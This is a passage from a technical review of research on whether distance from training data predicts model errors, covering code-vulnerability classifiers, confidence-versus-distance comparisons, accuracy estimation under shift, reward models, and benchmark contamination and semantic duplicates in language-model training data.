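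The distance was also a weak predictor of a different model's errors. Ievtushenko and colleagues used distances from the original CodeBERT to rank the errors of Qwen2.5-Coder, whose accuracy fell from 0.680 in the nearest tenth of functions to 0.539 in the farthest. The AUROC was 0.556. With 1,690 functions, this result is unlikely to be due to chance, but a team that used the distance to choose functions for review would do only slightly better than by choosing at random.

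The paper proposes accepting the classifier's answers on the 30% of functions nearest the training data and leaving the other 70% to reviewers. However, 28% of the accepted answers would still be wrong. A more accurate classifier might make this arrangement worthwhile, since CodeBERT takes less than 5 milliseconds per function.

### Errors that distance did not explain

The average distance was about 0.49 for the two familiar groups and about 0.65 for new types of repair and unseen projects. Code with flaws disclosed in 2024 was farthest away, at 0.705. But the classifier was more accurate on this code (57.4%) than on functions from unseen projects (51.7%), so ranking these two groups by distance would put their accuracy in the wrong order.

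The gap in accuracy is less certain than the paper suggests. The groups have about 121 and 148 pairs, and the 5.7-point difference is about 1.8 times its standard error after allowing for the pairing. A difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the classifier were equally good on both groups. The result is good evidence that the later code's extra distance didn't make it much harder to classify, but weaker evidence that unseen projects are harder.

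Ievtushenko and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction in which the code moved. The later code moved away from all the training data, whereas patched functions from unseen projects moved towards the vulnerable training functions. Unseen projects were the only group in which patched functions were on average closer to the centre of the vulnerable class than to the centre of the patched class, and the classifier wrongly flagged 50.7% of these patched functions as vulnerable. The paper reports that later code had the highest share of missed flaws, at 45.5%, but its figures for unseen projects imply a share of 45.9%. The two groups therefore differed mainly in false alarms, which fits the explanation.

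Distance also did not predict which class of flaw would be hardest to classify. The classifier had its lowest accuracy, 54.2%, on "use after free" flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already released. This class had 1,636 training examples, and its average distance of 0.566 was slightly below the average for the whole test set. Out-of-bounds writes had a similar average distance, 0.546, but the classifier was right on 72.2% of them. Across all seven classes, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.4, which is weak evidence with so few classes. Ievtushenko and colleagues suggest that "use after free" flaws are hard because they depend on the order of events across a program, which short extracts often don't show.

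The paper concludes that a large distance is "a necessary but not sufficient condition for severe degradation". The later code supports the claim that it is not sufficient, but the "use after free" flaws contradict the claim that it is necessary, because they were closer to the training data than the later code and the classifier did worse on them. Their average distance could combine easy nearby functions with hard distant ones, so a stricter test would look at nearby functions alone. The classifier got 17% of functions wrong in the nearest tenth and 28% in the nearest three tenths. A large distance was therefore not necessary for individual errors, and on these data it probably wasn't necessary for a whole class to be difficult.

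### Distance compared with confidence

A distance that predicts errors is only worth computing if it improves on the classifier's own confidence, which takes almost no extra computation. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made confidence the standard baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, where they observed that correctly classified items tend to receive higher confidence than misclassified or out-of-distribution items.

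The code study doesn't show whether distance or confidence predicts errors better. Qwen2.5-Coder's average confidence fell only from about 0.81 in the nearest tenth of functions to 0.78 in the farthest, while its accuracy fell by 14 points. Ievtushenko and colleagues infer that a system using confidence alone would miss the drop in accuracy on distant code. That is true of average confidence, but confidence could still help separate correct from incorrect outputs among functions at the same distance. They report no error AUROC for confidence to compare with the 0.556 for distance.

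In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on eight tasks. They withheld up to half of a classifier's answers, starting with the least certain, and measured how much performance improved on the rest. In the table, a score of 0 matches withholding answers at random, and 1 matches withholding the wrong ones first. The hybrid combines Mahalanobis distance with a measure of how ambiguous the answer is.

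| Task | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting death from hospital notes | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Diagnosis from outpatient notes | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.40 |
| Assigning medical codes | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Depression, essays | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Depression, social media | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Anxiety, letters | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Anxiety, descriptions | −0.29 | 0.11 | −0.16 |
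| Anxiety, COVID-19 data | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Each score beat the other on four tasks, but most of the differences were small. Confidence did clearly better on outpatient notes and depression essays, and distance did clearly better on anxiety descriptions. On outpatient notes, distance was slightly worse than withholding answers at random. The results in the last four rows varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.1 to 0.2, so they show little except that neither method worked well.

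The first row may contain an error. With two possible answers, confidence and entropy (another measure of how evenly a classifier spreads its probabilities) always rank items in the same order. Their results are identical on the five mental health tasks, but for hospital deaths the paper reports 0.38 for confidence and −0.27 for entropy.

Vazhentsev and colleagues recommend hybrids, and the first three rows give some support for this. Another hybrid, which used a different measure of density, did best on the outpatient notes with 0.47. Withholding the 40% of answers it rated least certain raised accuracy by 15%. However, the study tested six hybrids and the best one varied by task, so a team would need labelled data to choose between them.

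Distance and confidence may complement each other because they use different information. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a finding that Mahalanobis distance detects anomalies through features that are not useful for classification. Those features would help a detector recognise a new source, but they are less likely to explain the classifier's mistakes because it doesn't need them.

An independent encoder is practical because a team can use it with several models. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) reports that using a single embedding model to filter out unreliable predictions raised accuracy on the remaining items for a range of classifiers. Higher accuracy after filtering shows that distance is better than chance, but to show that it is also better than confidence, a team has to withhold the same number of items by each method.

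### Using the labels of nearby training items

A nearby training item is less reassuring if its label differs from the model's answer. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, therefore adjust a classifier's confidence using both the distances of the K nearest training items and their labels. A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and converts these scores into probabilities. Their method first multiplies all the scores by

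W = (α/K) Σ exp(−dₖ/τ) + λ(S/K + b),

where dₖ is the distance to the kth neighbour and S is the number of neighbours whose label matches the classifier's answer. The constants α, τ, λ and b come from labelled validation data. A small W pushes the probabilities towards equality, but it never changes which answer has the highest probability.

Suppose the scores are 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", which would normally give a confidence of 0.88. With three neighbours, α = λ = 0.5, τ = 1 and b = 0.1, the results are:

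| Neighbours | W | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distance 0.1, all labelled positive | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Distance 0.1, all labelled negative | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Distance 3, all labelled positive | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Distance 3, all labelled negative | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Hashimoto and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on IMDb and tested it on IMDb and Yelp. On IMDb, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 4.4 points to 1.3 with distance alone and to 1.0 with labels added. On Yelp, it fell from 4.7 points to 2.2 and 1.5, respectively.

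The neighbours mostly corrected how high the confidence was, and did less to identify which answers were wrong. The measure for identifying wrong answers compares the order in which a method would withhold answers with the best possible order, and lower values are better. On Yelp, it was 11.8 for ordinary confidence, 11.0 with distance, and 9.9 with distance and labels. MC dropout, which runs the classifier several times with parts of it randomly switched off, reached 10.0 without using neighbours, but it takes more computation.

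Small edits remain a problem even when the confidence estimate uses the neighbour's label. The complaint "the battery never lasts all day" is close to a positive training review, so confidence stays high if the classifier wrongly labels the complaint positive, which matches the neighbour's label, and falls if it correctly labels the complaint negative.

Ievtushenko and colleagues also used neighbours' labels to study false alarms, meaning patched functions that the classifier flagged as vulnerable. Of the ten training functions nearest to a false alarm, 51.1% were vulnerable on average, compared with 46.0% for patched functions that the classifier got right. Their best measure compared a function's distances to the ten nearest training functions of each class, and it distinguished false alarms from correctly classified patched functions with an AUROC of 0.636. On a closely related measure,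 the share of false alarms rose from 9.4% in the tenth of patched functions relatively farthest from vulnerable code to 58.8% in the tenth relatively closest to it.

They recommend this signal for flagging doubtful alerts before they reach developers. But the analysis included only patched functions, and a developer who receives an alert doesn't know whether the function has been patched. A function with a real flaw should also be close to vulnerable training code. The embeddings also came from the classifier, which had learned to group functions by label, so closeness to vulnerable code may partly reflect the classifier's prediction.

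### Counting distant items as errors

*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) introduces ATC-Dist, a simple method that combines confidence with distance to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data. ATC-Dist builds on Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation items below it equals the model's error rate on the validation set. On new data, ATC counts items above the threshold as correct and the rest as wrong.

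ATC-Dist adds a distance limit to ATC's confidence threshold. It computes each item's average distance to its 25 nearest training items, using embeddings from the model's last hidden layer, and sets the limit at the 99th percentile of these distances on validation data. An item counts as correct only if its confidence is above the threshold and its distance is within the limit. If 850 of 1,000 new items pass the confidence threshold but 50 of these exceed the distance limit, ATC would estimate 85% accuracy and ATC-Dist would estimate 80%.

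ATC-Dist was tested on 13 image classification tasks, with 18 to 259 models per task. A version with a separate distance limit for each class was the best method, or statistically tied with the best, on 10 of the 13 tasks. Its median estimation error was 30% lower than ATC's and 27% lower than that of COT, which compares the model's predicted probabilities with how often each class occurs in the source data. For classifiers trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, ATC's estimates were wrong by 49.5 percentage points on average, and the basic version of ATC-Dist reduced this to 17.4.

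ATC-Dist did worse than ATC on photographs of wild animals, where the average error rose from 7.2 points to 7.9, and to 9.1 with separate limits for each class. Roschewitz and Glocker blame the validation data, which lacked some of the animals and so gave poor limits. In another task, models trained on photographs had to classify paintings, cartoons and sketches. ATC-Dist reduced the average error from 46.0 to 26.3 points, but COT reached 12.6. Roschewitz and Glocker acknowledge that ATC-Dist can be too pessimistic after a very large shift, because it treats every distant item as an error, but they argue that underestimating accuracy is safer than overestimating it.

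This assumption could fail badly on text. In the experiments by Baran and colleagues described earlier, nearest-neighbour distance separated Yelp reviews from IMDb reviews with an AUROC of 97.5%. If both sets of distances followed bell curves of equal width, about two-thirds of the Yelp reviews would lie beyond the 99th percentile for IMDb. ATC-Dist would then estimate an accuracy of at most 33%, although Pokharel and Agrawal's IMDb classifier was 87% accurate on Yelp. The two teams used different classifiers, so this is only an illustration, but anyone applying the method to text should first check on labelled data that the model misclassifies most distant texts.

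ATC-Dist can also estimate overall accuracy well while misidentifying which items the model gets wrong. If it counts 50 correct answers as wrong because the items are far from the training data, and 50 wrong answers as correct because the items are close and the model is confident, the errors cancel and the estimate is perfect. To use the rule to choose items for review, a team would need to measure the rule's item-level errors separately.

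### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's responses, usually after training on pairs of responses in which people or another model preferred one. Developers use the scores to train language models, so errors on unfamiliar responses can affect those models. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that reward models lost more accuracy when the responses shifted than when the prompts did. A distance that compares only prompts with the training data would therefore miss the shift that reduces accuracy more.

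*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets, using fixed embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them on one of the four, UltraFeedback. Its measure of how well the training comparisons cover the test comparisons, called connectivity, helped to explain differences in accuracy that the size of the gaps between the models' scores did not. This is modest evidence because there were only four training datasets, and it concerns accuracy on a whole test set, not errors on single responses.

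*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that responses' distance from the training data and a reward model's uncertainty about them could move in opposite directions. The experiment used language models trained on preferences with different values of β, which controls how strongly training keeps a model close to its starting point. For each response, the researchers measured the cosine distance between its embedding in the reward model and the average embedding of a sample of the training data. As β increased, the responses moved closer to the training data, but the reward model's uncertainty about them grew. The rank correlations with β were −1.00 for distance and +1.00 for uncertainty, though perfect correlations are easy to get if there are only a few values of β.

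The paper attributes the uncertainty to responses that were less varied and fell in a region where several versions of the reward model disagreed. The distance measure may also have contributed, because a response can be close to the average of the training data without being close to any training example. Measuring distance to the nearest training example would test this explanation, and human ratings of the responses would show whether the uncertain scores were wrong.

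## Searching the training data of large language models

Most of the classifiers described so far learned from thousands of labelled items, and their developers could compare a test item with every training item. A large language model learns from trillions of tokens in several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token of web pages, books and program code. In post-training, developers refine it with example answers to prompts, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Few developers publish these data.

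In a corpus this large, almost every test question has a neighbour on the same topic, so a short distance no longer separates familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. People reading a benchmark score are usually more concerned with whether a training text reveals the answer. A web page on adding fractions is close to the question "What is 2/3 + 1/5?", but a model trained on it still has to do the sum. If the training data includes a forum post that asks the same question and answers "13/15", the model could recall the answer instead.

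*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a tool for exact text search in internet-scale corpora, lists four ways in which benchmark questions get into web text. The benchmark's designers may have taken them from the web, other benchmarks and online quizzes may reuse them, and blogs and papers quote them as examples. Sometimes a question happens to match text that someone else published. Most of the contaminated questions that the tool found appeared with their answers.

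### Filtering by shared word sequences

Developers try to keep test questions out of the training data by decontamination, which means removing text that matches benchmark items. Most look for long n-grams. According to *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination* (Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI used runs of 8 words for GPT-2 and 13 for GPT-3. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine model reports, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method the reports name compares strings, using n-grams of 10 to 20. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a semantic filter but does not describe it.

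Searching for long n-grams misses paraphrases, because changing every thirteenth word of a question breaks every 13-word match. It can also miss short questions. "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere", a problem from the programming benchmark MBPP, has only ten words, so the question alone contains no run of 13.

Some developers now also search with embeddings. *IronLLM* (2026), a paper on a small language model, searched the pretraining data for 5-word runs, giving rare runs more weight, and searched the post-training data with embeddings. It counted a post-training text as contaminated only if the text matched a benchmark item in both meaning and what it asked for. Leaving out the contaminated questions changed the model's score little on most benchmarks.

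### The search of Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues ran a much larger search for what they call semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words, or a more general problem that includes the test problem. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. The search had four steps.

1. They embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 GB of text. This took about two days on eight high-end graphics processors.
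2. For each benchmark problem, they found the closest 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets by cosine similarity. From these they took either the 100 closest or a random 100.
3. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, judged whether each text was a semantic duplicate of the problem. The larger Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the pairs that Flash had accepted.
4. They labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the judge.

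They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of 468 problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. They then ran published filters on the duplicate pairs to see how many each one would remove:

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character matches, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-word matches, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
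| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The percentages would probably be higher for an unfiltered corpus. Olmo 3's developers had already decontaminated their data, which removed many of the pairs that a string filter can catch.

Exact copies of at least 49.5% of the 1,000 logic puzzles in the benchmark ZebraLogic also got into Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, an error that the developers have since fixed. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely cause. The gain is small for a model trained on about half of the test. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards right answers but doesn't show them to the model.

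### How reliable the counts are

In the hand check, the judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs that people had labelled as the same problem. When the training text contained a more general problem, the judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces duplicates and 16.5% of the MBPP ones. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their counts are lower bounds.

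This does not quite follow for CodeForces, because duplicates were so rare among the candidates that even a low rate of false matches matters. With 100 texts from each of five datasets, the judge assessed about 234,000 pairs, and the two models together confirmed 1,150. If they wrongly accepted one non-duplicate in 200, errors alone would produce about that many. The judge accepted none of the CodeForces pairs that people had labelled unrelated or merely related, but there were only 46 such pairs, too few to rule out an error rate of 0.5%.

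Many of the duplicates must still be real, because the closest match was a duplicate for 28.4% of CodeForces problems, and random errors would not concentrate among the closest matches. The MBPP result is much more reliable, since the closest match was a duplicate for 90% of problems. MBPP problems are also very simple, such as adding up a list or reversing the vowels in a word, so the web very likely contains them.

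The 76% also depends on a broad definition of a duplicate. Only a quarter of the CodeForces duplicates were near-verbatim copies or rewordings in the same language, while 63% had a different problem statement that the same algorithm solves. For example, one MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate asks for the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The problems become the same if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but noticing this is arguably part of what the benchmark tests. An evaluator should discount such items when testing whether a model can invent algorithms, but has less reason to when testing whether it can apply standard ones.

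A duplicate does not always supply a correct answer. The search matched the sphere problem to a C function that uses the formula (4/3) × π × x³. In C, dividing the whole number 4 by 3 gives 1, so the function's result is a quarter too low. The judge's instructions for MBPP were to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions.

### Cosine similarity as a sign of duplication

The search also measured how well cosine similarity identifies duplicates. Among about 128,000 pairs, fewer than 1% of those with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8, though few pairs were that similar.

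Similarity is therefore a good way to choose which pairs to examine, but not to decide which are duplicates. Suppose a search returns 1,000 pairs with similarity above 0.8, 70% of them duplicates, and 20,000 pairs around 0.55, 25% of them duplicates. A cut-off of 0.8 would wrongly remove 300 texts and find only 700 of the 5,700 duplicates. A cut-off of 0.5 would find all 5,700 but wrongly remove 15,300 texts. The right cut-off would also change with the encoder, for the reasons given earlier.

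Spiesberger and colleagues recommend replacing such cut-offs with a small open model trained to recognise duplicates. They trained two prototypes on their judge's labels. In a test, 97% of the pairs that the CodeForces prototype classified as duplicates were also labelled duplicates. However, a quarter of the pairs in that test were duplicates, compared with only about one in 200 of the original candidates. Among those candidates, the same error rates would make about two-thirds of the prototype's detections false. A developer could accept this, since removing some harmless texts does little damage, but the prototype would be too inaccurate for an auditor who wants to count duplicates.

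### Fine-tuning on duplicates and on near neighbours

To find out whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. They split each benchmark in half, trained the model on copies or duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items of both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the training items. The researchers also trained the model on the corpus texts that were closest to the benchmark without being duplicates.

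One of the benchmarks was MuSR, a set of murder mysteries with two suspects each, so guessing gives 50%. Its artificial duplicates told a new story with the same underlying facts, or changed only facts that did not affect the solution. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a range where there were several versions of the training data:

| Training data | Tested on | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
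|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all items | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | same half | 87.9 | 48.4 | 63.0 |
| Exact copies | other half | 87.3 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | same half | 85.7–87.5 | 28.0–39.2 | 55.1 |
| Semantic duplicates | other half | 86.0–87.9 | 28.4–36.8 | 53.6 |
| Closest non-duplicates | all items | 65.3–68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

Training on duplicates raised MuSR accuracy by about 20 points, and by just as much on mysteries that the model had not seen in any form. Training on the closest non-duplicates made almost no difference on MuSR or MBPP, but lowered accuracy on ZebraLogic by 14 points. Most of the closest texts for ZebraLogic were easy puzzles of the same type, so training on them may have taught the model to reason too briefly for harder puzzles.

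Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the gains come from duplication, not topical similarity. This would matter to anyone who uses similarity to measure exposure, because a close neighbour would count only if it posed the same problem.

The MuSR results don't fully support this. The fine-tuning data contained no duplicates of the mysteries in the unseen half, only other mysteries in the same format, with different culprits and with solutions by Claude. Yet accuracy on the unseen half rose by 20 points. The corpus texts were not very similar to MuSR, since the closest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. So the experiment may show only that items of the same kind help and that loosely related texts do not. Fine-tuning the model on newly generated mysteries, with Claude's solutions but no link to any test item, would separate the two explanations.

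Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They paired each benchmark with a control meant to test a similar skill. Accuracy on the MuSR control, another set of detective stories, stayed between 25% and 30%. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because the model started at 28%, close to the 24% expected from guessing, and may have been unable to improve regardless of what it learned. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The pattern did not appear on MBPP, where semantic duplicates also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. This looks more like a general improvement in programming.

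Earlier contamination also makes the results harder to interpret. Olmo 3 had already been trained on about half of the ZebraLogic puzzles and on duplicates of every MBPP problem, so many of the "unseen" items were not new to it. MuSR, the only one of the three benchmarks with no known duplicates in the data, had by far the largest gains.

### Duplicates at a realistic rate

A model that trains on nothing but duplicates is an extreme case. In a further experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed duplicates with ordinary post-training data. They estimated that 4 in 10,000 training texts are duplicates of any given MBPP problem, because 40% of the closest 0.1% were. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, including four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries, and compared them with models fine-tuned on clean data. After ten passes through the data, the gains in percentage points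 were:

| Model | Mysteries with duplicates | Other mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 15.3 | 11.4 |

The Olmo 3 result is the least certain. Halfway through training, Olmo 3 showed no gain on the other mysteries, while the two Qwen models already did. Olmo 3's later gap arose partly because the clean model's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

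The rate of 4 duplicates per 10,000 texts may be too high for most benchmarks. In the roughly 350 million texts searched, it would mean 140,000 duplicates of each MBPP problem, which seems too many for a corpus with so much ordinary web text. The rate may be realistic for post-training data, which contain many programming exercises. For CodeForces, the search confirmed only two or three duplicates per problem, although it examined only 500 texts for each. Murder mysteries also made up 5% of the training data, because each of the 125 mysteries had four duplicates. A real corpus would reach that share only if it duplicated a whole benchmark at the same rate.

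### Copies that a model forgets

Finding a test item in the training data does not show that it affected the final model. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted exact copies of questions from seven benchmarks into pretraining data and trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch. They measured contamination as the gap in accuracy between the copied questions and 10,000 questions kept out of the data.

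The gap grew with model size and the number of copies, and shrank as the amount of other training data grew. The usual yardstick for the amount of data is the "Chinchilla" ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. At this ratio, the largest model correctly answered 52% of the held-out questions, 68% of those it had seen four times and 82% of those it had seen twelve times. But developers now often train on much more data. For a model with 124 million parameters, twelve copies produced a gap of 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount and no detectable gap at 15 times.

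The reason is forgetting. In one run, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies early in training and then continued with clean data. After further training on five times the Chinchilla amount of data, the gap had disappeared even for questions that the model had seen 144 times. New data were essential, because part of the gap remained when they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead.

They also tested a larger model, OLMo-7B (a predecessor of Olmo 3), by inserting four copies of each question from four benchmarks partway through its training. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain was gone. They estimate from the settings of the training algorithm that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data. This estimate is rough because they could not run the experiment at that scale.

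These findings seem to conflict with those of Spiesberger and colleagues, but the two studies differ in when the model saw the duplicates. In the MuSR experiment, the model trained ten times on four duplicates of each mystery in the final stage of training, with no new data afterwards that could make it forget them. Much of the contamination in Olmo 3 is in post-training data, which the model also sees last. Natural duplicates in pretraining data are probably scattered throughout those data, and Bordt and colleagues found that questions spread evenly over training had the strongest effect.

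The studies also measure different things. The gap in accuracy between copied and held-out questions doesn't include any gain that both share. On MuSR, training on exact copies raised accuracy on both halves by more than 20 points but produced a gap of only 0.6 points. The experiments with small models would miss such a shared gain. The OLMo-7B experiment would detect it because it compared the model with an uncontaminated version of itself, and most of the gain in that experiment did fade. However, it tested only exact copies, and nobody appears to have run the same test with semantic duplicates.

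The location of a match in the training data matters as well as its closeness. A near-copy in the post-training data is more worrying than one in the first tenth of the pretraining data.

### Closeness of a whole corpus to a benchmark

Other recent work compares a benchmark with the corpus as a whole. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how common a benchmark's words are in the training data. If Q(w) is the share of word w in the benchmark and P(w) its share in the corpus, their measure is

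UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w), summed over the benchmark's words.

A lower unigram cross-entropy (UCE) means the corpus is closer to the benchmark. If every word of the benchmark becomes twice as common in the corpus, UCE falls by one bit.

They trained models of 0.4 to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on up to four web corpora and tested them on ten benchmarks. On every benchmark, corpora with a lower UCE produced higher accuracy. UCE also captured exceptions to the corpora's general reputation. The older corpus C4, for example, was closer to HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, than two newer and better-regarded corpora were, and models trained on C4 scored higher on it. These rankings are limited evidence because they compare so few corpora, and the corpora differ in much besides their vocabulary.

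Kim and colleagues dealt with this in a second experiment by selecting documents within one corpus. They kept between 20% and 80% of the corpus, choosing the documents that brought its word frequencies closest to those of seven target benchmarks, and trained each model on the same number of tokens. In one corpus, accuracy on the seven targets rose by about 14 points for each one-bit drop in UCE, and in another it rose by about 8. The actual changes were smaller, since selection lowered UCE by only about 0.4 bits in the second corpus. Average accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no consistent trend.

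Closeness to the training data therefore predicted accuracy here, but accuracy improved mostly on the benchmarks that had guided the selection. The MuSR result was similar, though it involved duplicates rather than ordinary web pages. This pattern also makes it less likely that the selection simply picked better documents, since those should have helped on the other benchmarks too.

Embeddings can also guide the selection. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) scores pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Comparing every document with every example would take too long, so the method trains a small classifier to predict which documents would rank in the top 10%. When Kim and colleagues tried this method, it raised accuracy on the target benchmarks but lowered it on the others. The word-based filter did better on the targets in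 three of four comparisons.

Hidden copies of the test questions could explain part of these gains. Kim and colleagues checked for copies by searching for 13-word matches. When they removed the matching documents and retrained a model, its gain fell only from 4.1 to 3.4 points. But 13-word matches miss almost all semantic duplicates, so the check cannot show how much of the remaining gain came from paraphrased test items.

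The measure ignores word order, and it did not rank corpora correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English. The experiments used small models without post-training, so they don't show whether vocabulary matters as much for the assistants that people use.

### When the training data are not available

Most users of a language model can't search its training data, so researchers have proposed several substitutes. The simplest is to search a public web corpus with a tool like the one in *Infini-gram mini*. If a test question is in the corpus, the developers of a closed model may well have collected it too, but a question missing from the corpus could still be in data that they bought, wrote or generated.

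A second approach looks for signs of exposure in the model's behaviour. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) measures how a model's confidence changes when the prompt includes other items from the same dataset. These examples usually help with an unfamiliar dataset but help less, or even hurt, with one the model has memorised. Training on related data can also raise the score. Some datasets that a model had never seen scored as high as 60%, including a book from Project Gutenberg, a source well represented in the training data. A high score therefore suggests that the model has trained on data similar to the benchmark, but does not prove that it has seen the test items.

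*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well, as a stand-in for exposure. Across 32 models and 89 benchmarks, it looks for tokens in web text whose perplexity predicts a model's score. With over 8 billion tokens to choose from and only 32 models, many tokens would fit the scores by chance. Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by discarding all but about 1% of tokens and penalising each one they add, but a cautious user would still check the predictions on models not used in the selection. The method also needs token probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

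Users can also check for memorisation by changing the test. A model that has memorised "What is 123 + 456?" should do worse on reworded questions or new numbers. But rewording can itself make a question harder or easier. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues showed this by testing the older model Llama 2 on seven phrasings of addition problems. Before fine-tuning, the model did much better with "Find the sum of" than with "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values". After they fine-tuned it on some of the number pairs, it sometimes did better on new pairs in an easy phrasing than on familiar pairs in a hard one. Comparing scores before and after rewording therefore can't alone prove contamination or rule it out. Testing an uncontaminated model on both versions would show how much harder the new wording is.

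Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control benchmark from the same field alongside each main benchmark, if the model scores well above chance on the control. If a new model improves on the main benchmark but not on the control, the gain may be shallow. They also favour benchmarks that developers keep refreshing, although Mehrbakhsh and colleagues note that a new benchmark can leak as soon as someone publishes it or uses it to test a closed model.

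Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, give every model the same preparation instead of trying to measure exposure. They fine-tuned 61 models on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Fine-tuning raised the average Kendall's τ between the rankings from two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. This suggests that much of the disagreement between benchmarks came from how well each model's training had happened to prepare it for each benchmark.

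The method requires permission to fine-tune the models and a benchmark with enough training examples. It also ranks models by how well they perform after fine-tuning, which may not interest someone who plans to use them as they are. It evens out the models' familiarity with a type of question, but a model that has memorised particular test answers would keep that advantage.
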